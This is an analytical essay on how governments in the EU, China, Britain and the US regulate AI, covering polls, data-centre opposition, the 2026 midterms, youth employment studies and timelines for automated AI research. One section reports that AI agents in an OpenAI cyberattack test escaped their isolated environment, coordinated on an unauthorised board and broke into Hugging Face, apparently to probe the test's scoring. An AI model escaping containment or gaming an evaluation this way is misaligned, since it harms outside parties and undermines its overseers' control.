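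The EU took much longer to implement the Act than to propose it. Bans on uses such as social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour, applied from February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect that August, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine them. Most rules for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed were late, and European leaders had begun to worry that regulation was hurting competitiveness. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which became law in July 2026. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028.

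An early law gave European officials powers over frontier developers in time for the events of 2026. But politicians can weaken or postpone an early law before it has any effect, and the hiring rules they postponed were among those that would have affected ordinary workers most directly.

China moved faster because one agency could write the rules. The Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and a softer final version took effect in August. Companies must keep content that the state forbids out of their public chatbots, and must pass a security assessment if the chatbots could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated material.

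The Chinese rules show that a government can bind AI companies within months if it feels threatened, in this case mainly over the Communist Party's control of information. Hall's explanation, that politicians fear electoral punishment for job losses, hardly applies in China because voters cannot remove the government. The rules are also poor evidence of whether China would act early against a model that might escape its developer's control.

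Britain built expertise without passing a law. Its Labour government promised in 2024 to set binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the autumn of 2026. Attention after ChatGPT led Britain to create an institution that has outlasted the legal duty Biden's order imposed in the United States.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second window opened with an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but from 11 to 13 July they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

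METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked. So they were apparently using somebody else's computers to pursue a good test result, rather than to harm anyone.

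Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Neither company knew at first what had happened, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The attack killed nobody and hardly affected people outside the industry, so it was a very mild warning shot.

Advocates quickly saw an opportunity. In *What should the EA community be doing now*, a forum post from 25 July, Leong (2026) argued that the attack had opened the Overton window wide, but that it might close again, as it had after ChatGPT. One person replied that the attack was the first AI development his mother had heard of. Another described Reddit users who hated data centres but dismissed the attack as marketing for AI companies. The second reply supports campaigners who argue that people will misread an incident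 unless they already have some understanding of AI risk.

The same reply mentions an early response in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. This was a quick start compared with the 15 months between the SolarWinds hack and the passage of CIRCIA, but the Lieu-Moran bill is still only a proposal.

### Executives ask for a slower pace

*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that AI agents from large technology companies breached the websites of businesses, research institutions and several government agencies. In September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%.

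On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to control the pace of frontier development. He wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on pace, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed pacing, and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's position. Some companies also paused parts of their own work.

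Three days later, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported little urgency in Washington, even though business leaders asking for restraint ought to make regulation easier. Fear of harming an important industry is one of the main reasons politicians hesitate. Trump said that the United States had to stay ahead of China. AP also notes that it was unclear what government supervision would involve in practice, or how much of it the companies would accept.

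### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls and said they would work with independent auditors to check whether AI systems behave as their designers intend. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* points out that the accord states no consequences for companies that don't comply. Trump has called this approach "self-policing".

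An accord can still change behaviour, because a company that publicly promised an audit and then refused one would have to explain itself to customers, staff and the press. The text also left room for later regulation, according to AP. But a company is most likely to break a promise when keeping it would hurt the company most, for example if an auditor objected to a release while a competitor was about to overtake it.

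The episode closely resembles July 2023. Both times, AI alarmed the public, company leaders said they wanted oversight, and the White House collected promises. A product and some predictions caused the alarm in 2023, while real attacks caused it in 2026. Despite this stronger evidence, the federal government had not adopted a binding rule by the end of 2026. But in California, the attack led Newsom to order new recommendations on evaluators and a kill switch within ten weeks.

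Congress took no binding action on AI before the midterms, even though AI agents were breaking into computers. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that in the Senate's last week before the elections, only one AI measure had a plausible chance of passing, a "relatively toothless" attempt to limit what AI adds to household electricity costs. The House was already in recess until November.

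### What the October polls measured

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, one of two large polls published in the second week of October, 57% of registered voters said that the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress, CNA reports. The poll also found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. It ran online for six days, ending on 5 October, and reached 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, with a margin of error of two percentage points.

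Jobs worried these voters more than anything else. Eighty-four percent said AI was a threat to American workers, while fewer said the same of foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). The question measures fear rather than experience, but politicians evidently don't need to wait for layoffs before voters connect AI with unemployment.

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey of US adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September. In it, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 8% said "too slow" and 27% said the pace was "about right". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Slightly under half said so of competing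 with China, which is Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

Polls found similar levels of concern before the summer's attacks, so the attacks may not explain these numbers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February, and YouGov (2026) found that 71% said "too fast" in May. In the October Reuters poll, 62% thought AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, roughly the same share as in August 2025.

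Answers to some poll questions have changed slightly. The progressive pollster Navigator Research found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six points from December 2025 (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a smaller Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. With samples of that size, a three-point rise could easily be chance.

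Public opinion about AI was therefore hostile before the break-in and not much more hostile afterwards, so the attack can't have moved politicians by changing most voters' minds. It probably worked by giving journalists a story, executives a reason to speak, and legislators an event to write bills about. In Kingdon's terms, the problem became more visible while the national mood stayed roughly the same.

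The polls also help explain why neither party hurried. Pointer reports that about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, while 23% put more trust in the Democrats and 21% in the Republicans. Earlier in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Matt Levendusky, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, saw in that result a chance for either party to gain by persuading the public that it had the right approach (Garekar, 2026, *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*). But a party with no advantage on an issue may prefer to campaign on something else.

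### Data centres and electricity bills

Opposition to data centres also drew politicians' attention to AI, and it started earlier. In November 2025, electricity costs were a leading issue in the New Jersey and Virginia governor's races. Georgia voters removed two Republicans from the state's utility commission after bills from the main power company rose six times in two years. AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that utilities across the country had sought or won rate increases worth more than $34 billion in nine months, over twice the figure for the same period a year earlier.

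Data centres caused only part of this. Analysts also blamed expensive work to modernise the grid and protect it from storms and wildfires. But a data centre is a large building with a known owner, which makes it an easier target than grid upgrades.

The reasons people give for opposing data centers suggest that most of them do not object to AI as such. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed data center construction in their own community. Asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed a broader distrust of AI or the industry.

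The two attitudes do overlap. In CBS News exit polls, reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), people who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the buildings have come to represent people's fear of losing their jobs. He has an interest in that interpretation, and it doesn't match what most people wrote in the August survey. It may still be true of some of them, since it is easier to object to noise than to a vague threat.

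This opposition changed what officials did much faster than fear of AI had. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the centre of AI development. In 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state shut down its automatic system for issuing them. Officials already had the power to stop what voters were complaining about, so they didn't need a new kind of regulation.

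### How much AI affected the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Commentators disagree about whether AI helped them, and much of the disagreement comes from how pollsters asked the question.

Few voters choose AI when they can name only one issue. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress, according to the Cato Institute. In NBC's October poll, 3% picked AI data centres as the country's most important issue. The economy came first for about four in ten voters and the state of democracy for about three in ten, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

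Polls give different results when voters can rate each issue separately. Pew Research Center found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and ahead of climate. In NBC's exit poll, 23% said data centres were a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% said "major". Together that is 56%, but voters could give the same answer for every issue on the list. The Cato Institute notes that AI ranked last in several of these exit polls, behind the cost of living and corruption.

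Both sets of results can be true, because more than half of voters cared about data centres but very few considered them the most important issue. The exit-poll question was also about the buildings themselves, so it is weak evidence of how many people based their vote on job losses or dangerous models.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that data centres mattered a great deal in the election. Its best evidence is the 41 local measures on them, most of which proposed bans, pauses or zoning limits. Opponents of data centres won all but two by Reason's count, and all but one by Talking Points Memo's. The Cato Institute adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some merely required extra approval. The votes also took place only where data centres were already controversial enough to reach the ballot.

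It is less clear whether the issue helped particular candidates. The analysis in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. Data centres may have won votes for Democrats, or people who had turned against Trump for other reasons may have come to dislike something he kept praising.

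However, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, as Reason acknowledges. Reason suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with little to campaign against. Alternatively, candidates in harder races may have chosen the message more often. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa attacked Abbott's pause as one "in name only" and defeated him, but Republicans were losing across the country, so she might have won anyway.

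These results suggest that supporting a local data centre is risky for politicians. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who do so and only 8% like them. There is little evidence, however, that politicians lose seats for voting against an audit requirement for frontier models.

### The bills planned for January

By early December, several bills and drafts to regulate AI were circulating in Congress, some with sponsors from both parties. They included rules like California's and federal safety standards for AI systems. Senator Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently and treat AI development as a national emergency. A new group called Irreplaceable is spending at least a million dollars on a campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, that demands a halt to all frontier AI development.

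Lawmakers had not yet settled what a final bill should contain or whether it should override state laws. AP reports that they were also undecided about creating a Senate committee for AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their bills with the White House framework from March. That would make the president more likely to sign them, but the framework mainly covers children, electricity bills, copyright and censorship. A law limited to those subjects could pass without requiring anything new of frontier developers.

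Trump is the largest obstacle to a federal AI law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Some Republicans have supported proposals to slow AI development. Nat Purser is more hopeful about a federal law than she was a year ago, though she campaigns for one and so has a reason to sound optimistic.

Earlier laws suggest roughly how long a new one would take to bind companies. If Congress introduced a bill in January 2027 and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, the law would bind companies from January 2028. It would bind them from November 2028 at the pace of New York's RAISE Act, and from October 2030 at the pace of the EU's first bans. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research before the earliest of these dates.

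### Which version of the claim survives

Every government this record covers has taken some action on AI before many people lost their jobs, so the strict version of the claim, that governments will do nothing until then, is false. Even Congress passed the Take It Down Act.

The moderate version, that early laws will be weak, describes American rules for frontier AI fairly well. State laws require developers to provide information, and the bill that would have required more was vetoed. The moderate version doesn't fit American chip policy, where rivalry with China led to severe restrictions very quickly, or the EU, whose AI Act bans some uses of AI and allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. European politicians later postponed much of the Act, so its critics could still say that early law is fragile. China imposed strong controls early, but for its own political reasons.

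Hall's claim was mainly about economic policy, where it has held up in Washington so far. By December 2026 Congress had not taxed AI companies, limited automation or passed generous support for displaced workers, although most voters saw AI as a threat to workers. Garekar attributes the hesitation to the technology industry's political donations and to the losses being thinly spread, unlike those from the factory closures that devastated whole towns. Unions have sometimes got further through their contracts than through legislation. In May 2026 an arbitration case brought by journalists forced the owner of Politico to shut down two AI tools that had produced reports full of errors.

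The other half of his prediction, that strong measures will follow once the jobs are lost, remains untested. Congress's inaction could also have a simpler explanation: Congress passes few laws on any subject, the president opposes this one, and the parties disagree about the states. Those obstacles would still exist during mass unemployment, though the pressure it created might overcome them.

The next Congress will help show which of the two explanations is right. If it passes a strong bill on frontier AI while unemployment is still low, and Trump vetoes it, then he will have caused the delay, not the absence of job losses. If Democrats can't agree on a bill even with majorities in both chambers, Hall's view that politicians need a more frightening kind of pressure will look much more plausible.

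## Whether job losses would come early enough to matter

Even if Hall is right that mass job losses would force governments to take strong action on AI, that action would help only if it came in time, and rules on frontier AI are needed sooner than payments to displaced workers. By December 2026, the American labour market had shown no mass displacement. Young workers were losing ground in the occupations most exposed to AI, but economists disagreed about whether AI was the reason.

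### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most influential evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at a fixed set of American firms. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do, then divided them into five groups.

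Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. The exposed occupations therefore had 89 young workers for every 100 they started with, when keeping pace would have meant 110:

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that it was growing by about half a percentage point a month, though the two published figures work out to a little under 0.4 points. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

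Employers produced the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. Leicht expects gradual losses like this to pass without alarming anyone.

The gap is also too small to show up clearly in national figures. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall and none of the missing workers found other jobs, the loss would be at most about 1.1% of total employment. Over the same period, total employment in the sample grew by 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%.

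Several results point towards AI as a cause. The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms or computer occupations, and when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. They also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to separate occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those where they mostly use it as an assistant. Young workers' employment fell where automation was common but not where assistance was, and the link with automation weakened steadily with age.

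Other results are less favourable. Young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves this gap to 9 points. In a second sample, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which chance could explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI affects work, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If so, adjusting for education also removes some of the effect of AI.

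The pattern is much weaker in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the survey, which is within the margin of error. ADP's clients are larger than average, so its payroll data may miss young people who found jobs at new, small companies. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. They present the results as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

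### Whether remote work explains the gap

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes much of the decline to working from home. It analyses 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise, and they learn less when they rarely sit near experienced colleagues. Employers that allow remote work therefore have a reason to prefer experienced workers.

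AI and remote work are hard to separate as explanations for the fall in junior hiring because the same occupations are exposed to both. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both measures, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. When Lambert and Schindler tested each factor alone, a large increase in either one predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers by 2025. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer junior workers.

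The timing also supports explanations other than AI. David Deming, a Harvard economist, said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. OPB also reports that a New York Fed analysis linked higher unemployment among young graduates to remote work and found that AI did not explain it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the same idea on the payroll data and got a different answer. Accounting for remote work reduced their estimate only from 18 points to 15. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in junior hiring. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler identify junior workers from the position and work history on online résumés, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age. Remote work also doesn't easily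 explain why the gap kept growing into 2026, years after most firms had settled their policies on it. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, so they can't show whether the newest AI models have changed the pattern.

Both explanations could be partly right. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work during the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate routine tasks that a machine could read, which made it easier for employers to hand those tasks to AI later.

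The cause of the decline affects when governments might act. If remote work caused most of it, displacement by AI has hardly begun, and better management could restore many of the jobs. If AI caused it, displacement has been visible since at least August 2025, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it, and Congress had still not passed a law on it 16 months later.

### Graduates and the national unemployment rate

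Employers hire many graduates in summer, so the summer of 2026 was an early test of whether much better AI models were keeping them out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with earlier summers.

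Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. The official rate leaves out graduates who want a job but are not actively looking. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, which covers what appears to be the same research, puts average summer unemployment for graduates at between 6.3% and 7.8% since 2022.

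This result is compatible with the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count jobs in exposed occupations, while Fairlie and Wu count people without a job. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop would widen the gap in the payroll data but would not count as unemployed. The government survey also reaches few people in such a narrow age group, so it could miss a moderate effect.

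Other studies also have mixed results. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that unemployment rose by 0.55 percentage points among graduates whose last job was in an occupation more exposed to AI, but the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in those occupations also increased. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment. They also cite research showing that freelance writers on one platform lost work within months of ChatGPT's release.

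The US unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Much of the fall came from a shrinking labour force. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) reports that about 1.04 million fewer people were working or looking for work than a year earlier. Subtracting the unemployed from the labour force gives roughly 164 million people in work in both months, so employment hardly changed on this measure. A separate survey of employers showed modest job growth.

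Retirement and tighter immigration probably explain much of the decline in the labour force. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that some economists now think unemployment could stay level even if the economy adds almost no jobs. AI could therefore reduce hiring considerably before the unemployment rate showed it. However, the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, so there is little sign that a large group has given up looking for work.

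Investment in AI is also creating jobs. Spending on data-centre construction reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, which helped construction firms add 95,000 jobs in the first ten months of the year. If this building boom ended just as firms began automating office work, both changes could raise unemployment.

### The distance to a two-point rise

Hall's two-point rise would take unemployment from 4.0% to 6.0%, or about 3.4 million more unemployed people if the labour force stays the same size. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected 6% unemployment in 2030 under rapid AI progress, which would only just reach that threshold. If the starting rate were 4.2%, the threshold would be 6.2% and the forecast would fall slightly short. Counting from November 2025 would put the threshold at 6.5%. These small differences mean little because Hall doesn't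 say which month to count from.

Even with rapid AI progress, the economists expect unemployment to barely reach Hall's threshold around 2030, and their overall forecast of about 5% would leave it only halfway there. According to Hall, they disagree more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how capable AI will become.

Some AI executives expect far more job losses. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. So far, forecasts of slower job losses have held up better. Fairlie and Wu note that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, has said he expected more displacement by now. But the larger losses could still come later, and none of this evidence comes from an economy where AI can already do most office work.

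### Slow displacement well before transformative AI

One possibility is that job losses build up for years before transformative AI arrives. The evidence from young workers fits this best, because the gap has widened steadily and employers have mostly cut hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that companies need time to reorganise even when the technology works.

In this order, legislators have the most time to act but may have the weakest reason to. A rise of two points by mid-2030 would average about 0.05 points a month, less than the rounding in the published rate. Older workers in secure jobs might notice only that their children were taking longer to find work. If economists were still arguing about remote work by then, voters would lack the clear story about AI that Hall thinks a backlash needs.

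### Sudden displacement shortly before transformative AI

Job losses could instead come suddenly, a year or less before transformative AI. If a job disappears only when AI can do all of its tasks, a new model that could do the last remaining tasks in many occupations would cause widespread dismissals after years of small changes. A recession could also cause sudden losses, because firms often use a downturn to make cuts they had put off.

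A rise in unemployment of one percentage point a month would be extraordinary. After the 2008 financial crisis, American unemployment climbed from 5% to 10% over 22 months, or about 0.23 points a month. Even Amodei's highest figure, 20% within five years, would average about 0.27 points a month. Unemployment jumped by about ten points in a single month in the spring of 2020, but governments had closed much of the economy. Sudden displacement therefore requires many employers to act at the same time, although they differ in their software, customers and legal duties.

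### Automated AI research before most job losses

The third possibility is that AI companies automate their own research before AI displaces many workers elsewhere. AI research is an unusually easy place to start because the work takes place on computers, experiments often produce a score, and the developers can use the new system themselves without having to persuade a customer to buy it.

Automated research could then speed itself up, because better AI does better research, which produces better AI. How fast this would go depends on whether each advance makes the next one easier. Suppose that the length of task AI can complete doubles in four months, and consider ten doublings, an increase of about a thousandfold:

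- At a constant pace, they take 40 months.
- If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take about 26 months.
- If each takes 10% more time, because good ideas or computing power run short, they take about 64 months.

These percentages are illustrative, but small differences in them change the result by years. Evidence from inside AI companies isn't yet enough to tell which is most accurate.

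The events of 2026 fit this order better than they fit sudden displacement. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up AI research, while national unemployment was lower than a year before. But speeding up a research team is still far from replacing it, and Naam's records from OpenAI point to slower progress. Slow displacement could be under way at the same time, since its first signs have also appeared.

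### A calendar for each order

Whether a response to job losses would come in time can be worked out from three quantities. Let *D* be the number of months from the first visible losses until unemployment has risen by two points, *L* the number of months from then until a law takes effect, and *R* the number of months from the first visible losses until AI companies have automated their own research. A rule on frontier AI comes in time if:

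*D* + *L* < *R*

For *L*, the calendar uses a fast and a slow speed of lawmaking from recent American history. The fast speed allows two months for Congress to act, because the bank rescue and the PATRIOT Act each became law within seven weeks of a shock, and one more month for payments to start through the existing unemployment system. The slow speed is based on ordinary AI laws, which took between 12 months (California's SB 53) and 23 months (the Take It Down Act) from proposal to enforcement. The speed of job loss and the dates for AI are assumptions, chosen to represent each order of events. Month 0 is the month of the first visible losses.

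| | Slow displacement | Sudden displacement | Research automated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in unemployment per month | 0.05 points | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Unemployment up two points | Month 40 | Month 2 | Month 4 |
| Emergency payments begin | Month 43 | Month 5 | Month 7 |
| Ordinary law in force | Months 52–63 | Months 14–25 | Months 16–27 |
| AI research automated | Month 72 | Month 6 | 12 months before month 0 |
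| Transformative AI arrives | Month 96 | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Worker support before transformative AI? | Yes | Emergency payments only | Emergency payments only |
| Frontier rules before automated research? | Yes | Only by emergency law | No |

If displacement is slow, ordinary legislation would come in time to help workers and, though only narrowly, to improve frontier safety. At the pace of the EU's AI Act, which took 45 months to reach its first bans, a frontier rule would take effect in month 85, more than a year after AI companies had automated their research. Workers would still get help before transformative AI arrived, but those who lost their jobs first would have waited more than three years even for emergency payments. Unemployment would not reach 8.5%, the trigger in Senator Wyden's bill, until month 90. If unemployment never rose by the full two points, or voters blamed something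 other than AI, there might be no crisis response at all.

If many people lost their jobs suddenly, there would be no time for ordinary legislation. Emergency payments would begin in month 5, just before the first people to lose their jobs used up the usual 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. This timing is possible because the unemployment system already exists. A new programme, such as a fund financed by a tax on AI companies, would first need staff, software and rules for deciding who qualifies.

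It is less clear whether job losses would come early enough to affect frontier safety. Congress could pass an emergency law in month 4, two months before AI companies automated their research. Such a law could order companies to stop a particular activity, but two months would be too short to train evaluators or develop tests. The president would also have to sign it. Newly unemployed voters would be demanding income and work, so advocates would have to persuade legislators to add rules on dangerous models to an economic relief bill.

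If AI companies automate their research first, *R* is negative, and the condition fails for frontier safety rules even if Congress acts the day unemployment rises. Emergency payments could still reach most displaced workers before transformative AI arrived, though they would start about a month after the first people ran out of ordinary benefits. If Congress moved at its ordinary pace, both worker support and frontier rules would come too late.

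The weakest assumption in the last column is that transformative AI follows automated research by two years. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project say a similar interval could last anywhere from six months to ten years or more. A ten-year gap would leave plenty of time to help workers and regulate later systems, but companies would already have automated their research without the rule in place.

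The calendar also covers only responses to job losses. A cyberattack or another visible failure could prompt action on frontier AI much sooner, as the Hugging Face break-in did in California.

### Whether job losses would leave governments short of money

Job losses could also make it harder for governments to pay for a response. Income and payroll taxes supply about four-fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that money comes from wages. When workers lose their jobs, the government loses the tax on their wages and may have to start paying them benefits.

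Growth in company profits would not automatically make up the difference, because governments often tax profits more lightly than wages and companies can move them abroad. If *t*ᵥ is the tax rate on wages and *t*ₖ the rate on profits, revenue holds steady only when:

(new profits ÷ lost wages) ≥ *t*ᵥ ÷ *t*ₖ

At illustrative tax rates of 25% on wages and 15% on profits, the government needs about $1.67 of new profit to replace the revenue from each dollar of lost wages. If income moves from workers to owners without the economy growing, the government loses ten cents of revenue for every dollar that moves.

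How serious this becomes depends on how many people lose work. Suppose each displaced worker had paid $15,000 a year in tax and now receives $25,000 in support, which costs the government $40,000 a year. Hall's two-point rise would then cost about $136 billion a year, under 3% of federal revenue of roughly $5 trillion, and Congress could easily borrow that much. Unemployment of 20% would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, more than a fifth of revenue. The federal government ran a deficit of around $3 trillion in 2020, so it could pay even this for a while, but lenders might charge more each year if the jobs were not coming back.

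State governments would run short of money much sooner. Almost all must balance their budgets, and they pay for ordinary unemployment benefits. In a severe downturn, they could cut spending on schools and health care while more residents needed help.

The argument is weaker if AI makes the economy grow very quickly. People still in work might earn much more and pay more tax, and profits might rise by far more than wages fell. Even then, the government would need some of the extra revenue for its own staff's pay and for future pensions, which rise with wages. Countries without large AI companies face a harder problem, because they could lose the wages while the profits went to firms based elsewhere.

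A legislature can raise the rate of an existing tax within weeks, but a new tax on AI profits would take longer because it needs definitions, collectors and a way to stop companies avoiding it. Governments would have time to create one if jobs disappeared slowly, but sudden losses would force them to borrow, raise existing taxes or cut spending. Frontier safety would suffer less from a shortage of money than income support would, because evaluators and inspectors cost very little compared with supporting millions of people.

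## How far short timelines should change the mix of work

If AI companies automate their own research before many people lose their jobs, a law passed in response to the job losses will come too late to govern that automation. Someone who expects this might conclude that advocates should spend the remaining time working on the companies rather than lobbying governments. Two AI safety strategists made the most explicit version of this argument soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They listed what they would do differently if AGI arrived before 2030 and gave a probability for each claim.

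### The case for working on companies

The strategists thought national governments were too slow because politicians would respond only after advocates had made voters care, which would probably take more than seven years. They saw a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI came before 2030. They set a high bar for "strong", such as a government forcing developers to isolate their best models from outside networks during training.

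Companies looked easier to influence if AGI came soon, because few were in a position to build it. The strategists counted fewer than 15 that might do so by 2030 and doubted that a newcomer could catch up within a couple of years. A researcher at a leading company who began to take the dangers seriously would probably work more on safety and less on making models more powerful. If AGI came later, more than 50 companies and some governments might be competing to build it, so persuading any one of them would achieve less.

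The strategists also advised taking more risks if timelines are short, accepting a wider spread between the best and worst results. For example, if a new organisation has good but not ideal founders, a funder with 20 years can wait for better ones, but a funder with five probably can't. They also advised against publicising the dangers of AGI, because governments would also learn from the warnings that AI is powerful, which might persuade them to build it sooner.

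The percentages attached to this advice compare short timelines with longer ones. The 75% for "Focus on corporate governance" is the probability that such work is more promising if AGI comes before 2030 than if it comes later. It is not the chance that work on companies would succeed or the share of effort it deserves. Work on companies could be more promising under short timelines and still be less useful than lobbying governments.

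One reader objected that the figure also leaves out how much more promising the work would be. Suppose there is a 75% chance that work on companies is worth 10% more under short timelines than under long ones, and a 25% chance that it is worth only half as much. Its expected value under short timelines is 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.95 of its value under long timelines, which is slightly lower even though the work is 75% likely to be worth more.

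The advice on publicity no longer applies, because the strategists meant it only for the period when governments knew little about AGI, and governments were signing declarations on AI risk by the end of 2023. The strategists still had reason to fear that a government would respond to warnings by trying to build a safe AGI before China built a dangerous one. Trump answered the 2026 calls for a slowdown by citing competition with China.

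### Why governments still matter

Several people replied that governments would be central however soon AGI came. One compared AI with cyberweapons. States directed the largest cyberattacks, such as Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, even though people in the late 1990s and 2000s had expected the private sector to lead in that field. A government could similarly fund and direct AI companies without building an AGI of its own.

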